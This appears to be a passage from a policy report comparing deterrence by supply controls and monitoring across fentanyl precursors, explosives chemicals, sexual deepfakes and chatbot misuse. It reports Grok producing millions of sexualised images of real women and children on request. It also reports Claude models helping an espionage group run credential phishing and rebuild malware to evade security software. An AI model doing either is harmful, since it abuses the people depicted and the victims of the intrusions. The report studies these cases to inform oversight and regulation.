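Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues published the most detailed reply, *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, in September 2026. They reasoned that if purity determines deaths, deaths should have risen while purity was rising. They compared the DEA's national purity figures with death rates in four regions from July 2022 to September 2023, when purity doubled from 12.8% to 25.8%, and from October 2023 to September 2024, when it fell from 24.7% to 11.2%.

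| Region | Change in monthly death rate as purity doubled | Change as purity fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20% | −49% |
| Midwest | −45% | −48% |
| South | −15% | −47% |
| West | +9% | −44% |

Only the West shows the expected pattern in both periods. In the Midwest, deaths fell almost as fast when the drug was apparently getting stronger as when it was getting weaker.

The original paper reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths. Two series that each rise and fall slowly will often correlate even if neither affects the other, so Dasgupta and colleagues tried the same comparison with economic data that cannot plausibly cause overdoses. Deaths correlated at 0.63 with inflation and −0.73 with consumer sentiment, both stronger than the correlation with purity. They then used transfer function models, which remove the part of each series that its own past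 predicts and test whether the remaining monthly changes move together. For the period when purity was falling, they found a statistically significant link between purity and deaths in the Northeast and Midwest but not in the South or West.

The purity figures are also doubtful. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA temporarily concentrated on wholesale seizures of 800 grams or more, which tend to be purer than what users buy. This may have created some of the apparent peak in 2023, and therefore some of the fall that followed. But it also weakens the critics' main test, because if purity did not actually double before September 2023, the absence of a rise in deaths is weak evidence that purity does not matter.

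Their national model still leaves room for a sizeable effect. It associates each percentage point of purity with 0.026 monthly deaths per 100,000 people:

- Fall in purity, October 2023 to September 2024: 13.5 points.
- Fall in deaths that the model associates with it: 13.5 × 0.026, or about 0.35 per 100,000 a month.
- Actual fall: 0.72 to 1.02 per 100,000, depending on the region.

Dasgupta and colleagues doubt that the whole association is causal. If it were, lower purity would account for a third to a half of the fall. Inaccurate purity data would tend to make this estimate too low, and a shared trend would make it too high.

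The timing of the declines in deaths suggests that they had more than one cause. Dasgupta found that 45 states reached their peak death rate before mid-2023, 25 of them in 2020 or 2021. In Toronto, deaths peaked in late 2020 and early 2021, although fentanyl there stayed strong until early 2024. A supply shock in 2023 cannot have started those declines, but it could have accelerated them, since deaths in all four US regions fell fastest in 2024.

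Lower purity also doesn't necessarily mean less fentanyl is on sale, as Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* points out. *Beyond the "fentanyl drought"*, a reply from INPUD, a network of people who use drugs, objects to treating a disrupted supply as a policy success and argues for a legally regulated supply.

### Rival explanations

Enforcement in Mexico may have mattered more than action in China. *Triangulating Friction Points in the Fentanyl Supply Chain* (Austin, Timbs and Potter, 2026) combines shipping records with data on seizures and deaths, and attributes a substantial part of the decline to operations that destabilised the Mexican cartels. NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, found in *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026) that the total volume of precursor shipments had stayed broadly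 stable since 2020 while the routes, companies and chemicals changed. That looks more like displacement and substitution than a general shortage, although a stable total could hide a shortage of the specific chemicals fentanyl producers need.

The explanation based on trouble among Mexican cartels does not easily fit Canada. More than two-thirds of the illegal laboratories that Canadian authorities dismantled between 2018 and 2024 were making fentanyl, according to the Government of Canada's *New and emerging drug threats in Canada*. Cartel trouble would not obviously affect those laboratories, whereas a shortage of Chinese precursors could affect producers in both Mexico and Canada.

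Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, of the Pittsburgh team, offer an explanation based on the pandemic instead. They found that overdose deaths surged after each of the three rounds of US stimulus payments in 2020 and 2021, and suggest that some people spent the money on drugs. They also argue that the pandemic pushed deaths above their long-run trend, so some fall was likely once it ended. According to the Cato Institute, they also raise the possibility that the surge killed many of the people at highest risk, leaving fewer to die later. Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026) found in *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve* that deaths in 2024 fell well below the trend, which a simple return to trend does not explain. The earlier loss of high-risk users could still help explain a drop below the trend.

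Fewer people may be using opioids. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites estimates that the number of Americans with an opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019. Deaths kept rising for several years after that, so this trend alone cannot explain a sudden fall from 2023. Dealers have also mixed fentanyl with sedatives that many users dislike, which may lead users to take less.

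Health programmes are harder to judge. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, examined wider access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and easier prescribing of buprenorphine, which treats addiction. They concluded that neither was likely to have had a substantial effect, but that changes in supply may have. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that many programmes expanded at once and may have achieved more together than each would alone. Reuter also co-wrote the supply-shock paper, so the two papers are not independent judgements in favour of a supply explanation.

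A weaker fentanyl supply probably made the 2024 decline steeper, but the evidence does not show by how much. The claim that Chinese controls weakened the supply is the least certain step in the argument.

### Why hasn't it worn off?

By April 2026 the decline in overdose deaths had lasted almost three years, longer than the effects of controls on methamphetamine ingredients usually lasted. The Partnership to End Addiction, an American charity, notes that the supply-shock paper does not explain why producers have not found other sources. India is already an alternative to China, and US intelligence agencies name both as primary sources of fentanyl precursors.

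For a time the effect seemed to be fading. The Buehler Center for Health Policy & Economics (2026), at Northwestern University, found that the decline slowed after July 2024. Reuter and colleagues suspected that producers had found new suppliers. The decline then sped up again between August 2025 and February 2026. China had finished controlling the UN-listed precursors in June 2025, and according to the DEA, some Chinese companies may have become reluctant to sell them and many producers in Mexico may be struggling to get them. The timing is consistent with the controls having an effect, but the evidence for China's role in 2023 was of the same kind and did not prove it.

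### Permits and summits

China has tightened its export rules mainly when relations with the United States gave it a reason to. In November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, it began requiring permits to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada. It added three chemicals after their meeting in May 2026 and two more in the week of their September meeting, according to Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

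Exporters need permits for the 18 chemicals only when shipping to the United States, Mexico or Canada. A separate list of 41 chemicals applies to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. Exporters shipping the listed chemicals elsewhere need no such permit, according to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026). A Mexican buyer could therefore avoid the permit requirement by ordering through a company in a third country.

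The Chinese government has limited incentive to close gaps like this. Its white paper says that fentanyl has done little harm in China, so closing them would mostly save lives abroad, while Chinese companies would lose sales. The government can also withhold help in a dispute. In 2025 it said that US tariffs had dealt a heavy blow to cooperation on drugs, and researchers on both sides of the supply-shock debate worried that it might ease its enforcement. Any attempt to restrict open-weight AI models would also depend on China's cooperation, since Chinese developers release many of the best ones.

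China's 2019 ban almost ended direct shipments, which shows what its government can do when it chooses to act. But China could not control what Mexican producers did next, and the United States has few ways to check how firmly China enforces its newer rules. The DEA closed its Shanghai and Guangzhou offices in 2024, leaving only those in Beijing and Hong Kong. *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* (Driscoll, 2026) reports that US federal drug monitoring has also weakened, which makes it harder for American officials to notice a change in supply before more people die.

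## Explosives ingredients and reports of suspicious purchases

Drug producers need a steady supply of ingredients, so blocking many of their purchases can cause a shortage that affects prices and purity. A bomber may need only a few one-time purchases, and bombers are too few to have a visible effect on market data. Governments restrict sales of explosives ingredients and also rely on sellers to report suspicious customers to the police. A report can expose a buyer even if they have already found another supplier.

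### Who may buy in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, has two lists of chemicals. Members of the public may not buy, import, keep or use chemicals on the first list above a set strength, though a country may issue licences for some of them. Before granting a licence, officials consider why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store it and whether they have a criminal record. A licence lasts three years at most. Anyone may buy chemicals on the second list, but sellers must report suspicious purchases from either list.

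| Buyer | Access to restricted chemicals | What the seller must check |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Only with a licence, where the country issues them | Identity and licence at every sale |
| Business or professional user | Allowed if the work requires it | Identity, company details and intended use, usually once a year |
| Another seller | Allowed | The same as for a business |

Sellers must also judge whether a business customer's stated use fits its trade, and keep the records for 18 months. Farmers count as professional users even if they farm part-time on a small plot.

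When sellers or online marketplaces consider a purchase suspicious, they must report it within 24 hours to a national contact point open day and night. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual amount or combination, refuses to show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The seller may refuse the sale but must report the attempt either way. Because the 24 hours start only when the seller becomes suspicious, the rule depends heavily on how observant sellers are.

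These rules replaced weaker ones from 2013, which the European Union concluded had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". Bomb makers can change ingredients quickly, so the European Commission can now add a chemical to the reporting list as a matter of urgency.

### Bans, licences and registers

A committee of scientists and security experts compared the options for the United States in the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). It considered four approaches to shop and online sales:

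- **A ban** on selling certain chemicals to the public.
- **A licence**, which could require a background check and proof of need.
- **A register**, in which buyers show identification and sign for what they buy.
- **No new restrictions**, but more training for sellers, better record-keeping and more reporting.

The committee found that no control was clearly best. A stricter control might keep chemicals from more attackers, but it would also prevent more lawful sales and might push more attackers towards other methods. Early evidence from Europe suggested that bans, licences and registers had reduced the amount of these chemicals on sale and made suspicious incidents easier to investigate, but had also placed some burden on businesses and users.

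The committee identified 28 chemicals of concern and put ten in its highest-priority group. All ten were available online, where sellers rarely meet customers and so miss behaviour that might seem odd in person. A buyer can also spread purchases over several shops and websites, so no single seller sees the combination.

Even perfect control of these chemicals would leave attackers with other options. In most explosives incidents in the United States, the bomber used commercial explosives, gunpowder or the filling from fireworks, perhaps because these were easy to buy legally. Terrorists have also attacked with knives, guns and vehicles.

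The National Academies suggest that manufacturers could make attacks harder by replacing the dangerous chemical in some consumer products with one that does the same lawful job but is useless for making explosives. Sellers would then not need to check purchases of those products, but many products may have no such replacement.

### How organised groups adapted

Authorities in Northern Ireland restricted individual chemicals, but the Provisional IRA, the main armed republican group, changed its methods and continued to cause as much damage as before. The National Academies therefore recommend controlling many chemicals together.

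Something similar happened in Afghanistan, where insurgents made many of their roadside bombs from fertiliser. The Afghan government banned the main type, ammonium nitrate, in 2010. Bomb makers kept getting it from Pakistan, where it remained legal, and later turned increasingly to a different industrial chemical.

Both examples involve organisations that could smuggle goods, test new mixtures and pass on what they learned. A lone attacker has less help and fewer chances to experiment, so restricting one chemical may hinder them more than these examples suggest.

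### A supplier's phone call in Texas

Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student living in Lubbock, Texas, planned a bomb attack alone. In December 2010 he bought two of the chemicals he wanted. In late January 2011 he ordered a third, often used in college chemistry classes, from Carolina Biological Supply, a North Carolina company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI charges Saudi in alleged terrorism plot* (2011), the company's president said it became suspicious a day after shipping the order. The company told the FBI and had the order returned.

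The freight company that Aldawsari had arranged to hold the parcel also became suspicious. It contacted the FBI and the local police on 1 February, the same day as the supplier's report, according to the Associated Press (2011).

When the supplier questioned Aldawsari, he falsely said that he was connected with a university and wanted the chemical for his own research. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012) reports that he then cancelled the order, placed another with a different company and later emailed himself instructions for making the chemical. If the first supplier had refused the sale without reporting it, he might have obtained the chemical elsewhere.

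But the FBI now had his name, and agents secretly searched his home, computer and email. They found a journal that described years of planning, along with research on possible targets. They arrested him on 23 February, 22 days after the two reports. He was convicted in 2012 and received a life sentence.

The federal prosecutor said that Aldawsari might have gone undetected without these reports. Prosecutors have reason to praise people who help them, but the claim is plausible. The Los Angeles Times noted that the FBI had caught other terrorism suspects through informants or undercover agents, which work less well against someone who plots alone.

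The order that exposed him was for a chemical in the lowest of the National Academies' three priority groups, so a reporting rule limited to the ten most important chemicals would not have covered it. His two earlier purchases had gone through, so at least some suppliers either noticed nothing or saw nothing worth reporting.

### One name on a list of 41

On 22 July 2011 Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway, first with a car bomb outside government offices in Oslo and then by shooting people at a political youth camp on the island of Utøya. He made the bomb mostly from fertiliser, which he bought after setting up a farming company and moving to a farm.

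Norway did not restrict sales of this kind of fertiliser until November 2011, four months after the attacks, although European limits had taken effect in June 2010. Even Norway's limits might not have stopped him, because they allowed sales to farmers and largely left sellers to work out whether a buyer really was one. The 22 July Commission (2012), the official inquiry, thought that a permit system might be necessary to make the limits effective.

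The Norwegian authorities received Breivik's name before the attacks. In late 2010, customs services from more than 70 countries began tracking shipments of chemicals that bombers could use, in a project called Global Shield. That December, Norwegian customs told the Police Security Service (PST) about a man who had imported one of these chemicals from a company in Poland. A customs official attached a list of 41 people who had also paid the company that year. The list included Breivik but did not show what anyone had bought.

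PST checked only the man named in the message. Its sections disagreed about who should handle Global Shield, and in May 2011 PST closed the matter without taking action.

In its 2012 review of its own work, *Evalueringsrapport*, PST concluded that even a much more thorough effort would not realistically have led to Breivik. A search would have shown police records on 22 of the 41 people. Three had known links to explosives, and several others stood out because they owned many guns or had been violent. Breivik owned guns legally, had a few minor offences, and had paid the Polish company 122 kroner, or about $20.

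The 22 July Commission was more critical, noting that PST had not compared the purchases with a list of warning signs, several of which matched Breivik's import. His company was new, the goods went to his home, and he was importing chemicals for a farm while living in a city flat. The Commission added that few successful terrorists appear in police records beforehand, so finding nothing there should not end an inquiry. If PST had kept looking, it might have discovered that he had bought a pistol and posted political views online.

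A confidential American customs report suggested that better coordination between Norwegian police and customs could have prevented the attacks, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Attacks could have been prevented* (2011). That seems too strong, because in hindsight Breivik's name looks far easier to pick out than it was in December 2010. The 22 July Commission concluded that PST could have become aware of him with better working methods, but found no grounds for saying that it could and should have averted the attacks.

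The best chance to catch Breivik may have come later, when he bought fertiliser in May 2011. PST concluded that if it had asked sellers to report unusual customers, this purchase could have led to a visit to the farm, where he was making explosives. But it called this outcome unrealistic because so many things would have had to go right. It also found no evidence that anyone had tipped off the authorities about the farm.

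In Texas, two companies reported a particular customer to the authorities because his behaviour had worried them, whereas in Norway the security service received a list of lawful payments, with nothing to suggest that one of the people on it was dangerous.

### What a report adds to a refusal

Refusing to sell to a suspicious buyer works only if every other available seller also refuses, but reporting the buyer can work even if they get the chemical elsewhere, because the police can still investigate.

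Suppose an attacker needs three chemicals from three different sellers, and each seller has a 20% chance of becoming suspicious. If suspicious sellers only refuse, the attacker tries another shop and will probably get everything. If they also report the attempt, the chance that the first three sellers make at least one report is:

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.49, or 49%.

With a single purchase, the chance would be only 20%. This is another reason to cover many chemicals, since each purchase gives a seller another opportunity to notice the buyer.

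However, the calculation assumes that one seller's judgement is independent of another's. A good cover story can deceive every seller, and Breivik's farming company gave him an ordinary reason to buy fertiliser. A report also achieves little if the police don't act on it. The same reasoning applies to companies that make DNA to order and to AI providers that report users.

Staff may also check a buyer's identity without becoming suspicious. In another Norwegian plot, a man ordered a chemical from a pharmacy, where staff asked for his name and telephone number but saw no reason to call the police. PST was already watching him and his associates, and had the chemical replaced with a harmless liquid, according to the 22 July Commission. The authorities could use the purchase to intervene only because they knew about the plot from another source.

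### How many leads come to anything?

The attacks prompted PST to go back through purchases from companies that Breivik had dealt with. The results give a rough idea of how often such leads matter:

- PST decided to contact 139 people, 29 of them from the customs list.
- Twelve people, or 9%, raised concerns after initial checks.
- PST gave particular attention to two of the twelve, whom it suspected of buying chemicals for explosives.
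- The authorities arrested one person, or 0.7% of the original 139.

Five of the twelve were interested in fireworks and similar devices, and one had imported chemicals to make drugs. An arrest does not prove a terrorist plot, so even 0.7% may overstate the share of dangerous people. But PST started from customer lists, whereas a seller who reports someone has usually seen something odd. Reports from sellers should therefore be right more often, though we can't tell from these figures how much more often.

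Following up every lead takes staff away from other investigations. PST had concentrated on people's intentions and paid little attention to who was acquiring the means for an attack. To change that, it would have to keep information for longer on many people who had mostly bought lawful goods, and PST doubted that this would be both efficient and fair to them. It also told the 22 July Commission that someone else should receive sellers' reports first and pass on only the unusual ones. This screening would save time, but the people doing it would need to know which details matter.

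### Why quiet years prove little

When homemade bomb attacks are rare, several years without one are likely even if a control does nothing. A government therefore can't show that a control works just by pointing to the lack of attacks since it began.

Suppose a country has one serious bombing every five years on average, at random times. The chance of five years without a bombing is 37% if the control has no effect and 61% if it halves the risk. After five years without a bombing, someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should raise their estimate that the control works from 50% to only 62%. The country would have to go about 15 years without a bombing before luck became an unlikely explanation, since a run that long would have a 5% chance of happening if the control had no effect.

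One attack is equally weak evidence that a control has failed, because a control that halves the risk still leaves a 39% chance of at least one bombing in five years.

As of 2018, the United States had not had a major vehicle bombing since the 1990s, even though most of the chemicals on the National Academies' list were easy to buy. Controls on shop sales are therefore unlikely to explain the lack of bombings. Perhaps few people tried, or the police stopped them in other ways, or they chose different weapons. A fall in bombings could also mean that attackers had switched to guns or vehicles, so a government would need to count those attacks too.

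Individual plots offer better evidence. Investigators can find out where an attacker looked for ingredients, which sellers refused or made a report, and what the attacker did next. Aldawsari's attempts to get the chemical elsewhere show that one supplier's suspicion did not deter him. But a deterrent is meant to make people give up, and those who do so before contacting a seller leave no such record. The National Academies recommend research into how much difficulty makes a terrorist switch to another material or method, and whether the new choice is more or less dangerous.

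## Sexual deepfakes made with hosted and downloadable image generators

A sexual deepfake is a realistic synthetic image or video that shows a real person in a sexual way without their consent. In the late 2010s, people made them with downloadable face-swapping software, which took considerable skill. It became much easier after August 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could run on their own computer. Hosted image generators with filters were available at the same time, so this kind of misuse provides the longest record of people choosing between monitored and unmonitored AI. Almost from the start, people refused by a hosted generator could switch to a free model open to everyone, whereas a refused buyer in the chemical cases had to find another supplier.

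### Offenders who avoid hosted services

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open models as the "tool of choice" for people who use AI to make sexual abuse imagery of children. The foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to remove it, attributes this partly to the lack of monitoring. Some dark web forums ban members who try to make this material with hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine. Their members fear that a company would keep records and that someone could trace the activity to them.

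These forum rules are unusually direct evidence of deterrence, but the offenders are avoiding monitored services rather than giving up. They get lower-quality output, since the foundation estimates that open models are several months behind commercial ones. The police also lose the evidence that a hosted service would have held.

The Internet Watch Foundation identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443 in a year when open video models became much easier to get. These figures imply that the number of still images fell by about a third. Offenders may have switched to video, but the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that the video total depends on where its analysts look and what the public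 reports. Analysts label an item as AI-made only if its source or metadata indicates this, so they miss some of the most realistic material.

### 34,439 models of celebrities

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) provides the best count of tools for making deepfakes of adults. It studied Civitai, a website where people share image models. Many of these models are small add-on files that adapt a general image model to depict one particular person. By the end of 2024, Civitai hosted 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", and users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since November 2022. The researchers also hand-labelled a smaller set of models from Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face. Of the 2,083 models in that set that depicted real people, 96% depicted women.

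Neither total measures how many deepfakes were made, because one download can produce thousands of images or none, and many of the models may have had no sexual purpose. Only 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". However, Civitai banned suggestive images of real people from its pages but allowed models that could make them, so uploaders had a reason to leave such tags off, and the share of models intended for sexual use is unknown.

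In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts, ending in March 2026, from a section of the anonymous forum 4chan and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes. A commercial detector attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion and its successor, and two-thirds of the videos to a single open model. Such detectors make mistakes, but the results are broadly consistent with the models that forum members shared with one another.

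About 56% of the deepfakes showed people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier research. Part of that difference comes from the choice of site. Earlier researchers studied marketplaces where makers chose the targets, whereas on 4chan anyone can ask for a deepfake of someone they know.

The people asking for images generally could not make them themselves and relied on a small group of skilled makers, one of whom posted 780 items. Open models had removed the provider's checks, but making the images still took work, and many users did not run the tools even on a forum that circulated free models and instructions.

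### What happened when Civitai lost its card payments

Civitai earned money by selling credits for image generation, so it needed a company to process card payments. Few companies do this, which makes payment a chokepoint even when the models are free. In April 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the site stopped people from earning money from content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor, and card payments stopped on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

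That month Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people. It cited payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

Many users moved their models to a rival, Tensor.Art. By July that site had also restricted models of celebrities under pressure from payment companies, 404 Media (2025) reported. Others organised to save the banned models and put them on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models of every kind. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 there. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025).

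Those 5,000 models equal about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai a few months earlier. Some of the rest were moved elsewhere, and nobody has established how many disappeared.

An archive that indexes models from other sites made deletion less effective. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) examined eight model-sharing sites and found 23,947 models advertised for purposes that such sites prohibit or restrict, about three-quarters of them sexual. A large batch of models from Civitai appeared on the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules and weeks before it banned models of real people. About 12% of the models they found were still available through the archive after their original site had banned them. Cui and colleagues found that 4chan members shared nearly all their sexual models through one such archive, and that the original site had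 deleted 63% of those at least once.

Wang and colleagues found 935 models of real people across all eight sites. Comparing this with the 34,439 on Civitai doesn't show how many the ban removed, because the two studies counted differently. The Oxford team counted everything with a certain tag, while Wang and colleagues searched for a list of keywords and kept only models openly advertised for a prohibited use.

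The archive mostly links to files stored elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of those files to just 424 accounts on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could therefore remove a large share of the files at once, though their owners could upload them again to another site.

No study has measured whether people made fewer deepfakes after the ban. The closest evidence concerns two other events that spring. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest deepfake sites, closed after losing a service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other sites until September. They used each site's other pornographic sections to estimate what would have happened without these two events,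 following the same method that researchers used to build a "synthetic" Mississippi.

Activity rose on all three sites. On one, the deepfake section gained 737 more posts a week than expected from the comparison. MrDeepfakes had received about 49,000 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, so its former users probably cannot account for the whole increase.

Better AI tools were also spreading in those months, which would have increased deepfake posts without affecting the sections used for comparison. The rise began before the vote on the site that gained 737 posts a week, and posts tagged as fakes did not change significantly on another site. The study is good evidence that the law and the closure did not suppress deepfakes on these sites in the first five months, but much weaker evidence that they caused the increase.

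### Nine days of Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users could ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photo of someone and post the result publicly. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in late December 2025, after Grok gained a feature for editing pictures, users began asking it on a mass scale to undress women and children in photos.

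Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared joke images that Grok had made. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December through 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

To estimate how many were sexual, the journalists ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model that detected women and another that detected sexual content, and checked a selection by eye. They concluded that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about three million among the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time. The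 group's figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children.

The group estimated a total of 23,000 sexualised images of children from the 101 in its sample. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The campaign group's definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear or underwear, so many of the three million images were much milder than those on deepfake forums. Neither method established whether the person shown had consented. The totals are a fair measure of how many sexualised images Grok produced, but they overstate how many a court would treat as intimate-image abuse.

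xAI then added restrictions in stages:

- **8 January.** X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell significantly, according to Conger and colleagues. Subscribers could still undress people, and Grok's website still did it free of charge, Futurism reported.
- **14 January.** X stopped Grok's account from altering photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* (2026) adds that xAI also promised to block such images wherever they are illegal.

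About a week later, Grok's account was ignoring most requests for bikini images, though it still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions on X did not extend to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. The public flood on X ended, but nobody outside the company can count the private images, so outsiders can't tell how much of the activity moved to the app and website.

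### Was it the ease or the audience?

Anyone determined to make sexual deepfakes could have used open models for more than three years before Grok's new feature arrived, but those models do not seem to have satisfied the demand, and a careless hosted service still added many more images. On the New York Times' lower estimate, Grok produced about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, while Cui and colleagues found about 590 deepfakes a day in their section of 4chan. Even if only one in a hundred of Grok's images had been as explicit as the 4chan deepfakes, Grok would have made about 2,000 such images a day. The comparison is rough, because 4chan is only one forum and people who run open models at home need not post what they make.

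One explanation is that Grok was easy to use. It required no installation, special hardware or skill, and millions of people already had the app open.

Another explanation is that Grok gave users an audience. A user could humiliate a woman under her own post, in front of her followers, and other people could see the result and copy the request. A model running on a home computer doesn't provide that audience. The volume also jumped when Musk drew attention to the feature, which suggests that publicity mattered. Grok had been removing women's clothes in images posted publicly on X since at least May 2025, according to a 404 Media report listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), so it was already easy to use and connected to a social network seven months before the surge. The new editing feature and Musk's posts came within days of each other, so we can't tell from the totals how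 much each contributed.

The number of images fell after the paywall of 8 January, which left the tool and audience unchanged for subscribers but required everyone else to pay. The drop is consistent with the view that small obstacles stop many people. But paying also attaches a name to the request, and public anger was growing, so some users may have stopped out of fear or embarrassment.

Better evidence that people choose tools for their ease comes from places without a built-in audience. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that websites that digitally undress people in uploaded photos receive more than 40 million visitors a month. These visitors could use an open model for free, but they go to a site that does the work for them. The people on 4chan who ask strangers to make images for them make a similar choice.

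Ease of use was therefore probably necessary for the surge, and the audience multiplied its effect. Banning such requests on Grok from the beginning would have prevented a lot of abuse that had not occurred in three years of open models. Most of the prevented abuse would have been casual and public, though some users would have gone to an undressing website instead. The ban would have had little effect on the child abuse forums, whose members were already avoiding Grok.

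### Laws on images and on the tools that make them

Lawmakers can target sexual deepfakes, whichever model made them, or the tools used to make them. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the law in England and Wales with US law. Their table covers AI-made sexual images of children and intimate images of adults who have not consented.

| Act | Children, England and Wales | Children, US federal law | Adults, England and Wales | Adults, US federal law |
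|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Not covered |
| Possessing one | Illegal | Illegal in some cases | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sharing one | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Making or supplying a tool for it | Illegal | Not covered | Illegal | Not covered |

US law is narrower, partly because of free-speech protections. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects wholly synthetic images of children unless they are obscene or show a real, identifiable child. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, a district court has since suggested that this protection may extend to possessing AI-made material in private, though not to producing it.

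The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made ones. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Removal helps victims whichever model the offender used, but only after someone has posted the image and the victim has found it. Making a deepfake of an adult and keeping it private breaks no federal law, though some states prohibit it.

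The Crime and Policing Act 2026 banned tools for making both kinds of image in England and Wales. The child abuse offence applies only to programs and services made with the intention of producing such material. It therefore excludes general image models with lawful uses, and would probably exclude a general chatbot such as Grok.

Some US states have their own laws on tools. Texas prohibits AI systems developed or distributed with the sole intent of producing child abuse imagery, and Tennessee prohibits tools designed for it. Minnesota prohibits whoever controls a website or program from letting users digitally undress identifiable people with it, whatever its main purpose, unless doing so takes substantial technical or artistic skill from the user. In effect, Minnesota has banned only the tools that are easy to use, which makes sense if most offenders won't make much effort.

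Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions yet in either country under the laws against tools. When the police seize a computer with an image model on it, they may find no adverts, prompts or revealing filenames to show what its owner intended. An offender can also combine several files that each have innocent uses. Researchers are developing ways to recognise an abusive model without generating anything illegal, but these methods are unproven against people who try to evade them.

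For developers, even testing whether a model can produce child abuse imagery may be a crime. The 2026 Act lets the British government authorise organisations to run such tests, but the scheme was not yet operating in November. The United States has no equivalent.

Police mostly have to catch users of downloaded models when they share or sell the results. In February 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, supported an operation in 19 countries against a group distributing fully AI-made child abuse material. Police identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests. Europol said the lack of national laws on such material had made the investigation exceptionally difficult. As of March 2026 the European Union still had no uniform ban, and its institutions were negotiating a directive that could outlaw the images and the models designed to make them.

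## Hacking, fraud and propaganda on monitored language models

Researchers can count sexual deepfakes because the people who make them often post them, but hackers and fraudsters hide their work, so most of what outsiders know about their use of chatbots comes from the companies that caught them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. It found no hacking, fraud or propaganda on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases below involve its other Claude models.

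### A spy group, an activist and a thief

Anthropic uses the code GTG-20006 for what appears to be a Russian espionage group. Its findings on the group match public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. Claude helped the group research its targets, run fake websites that collected passwords, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also rebuilt the group's malware when security software recognised it.

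The group copied email from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. It also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used them to reach guests. Anthropic banned the accounts and published technical traces that help other organisations recognise the group. Microsoft had already described the hotel attacks in July 2026.

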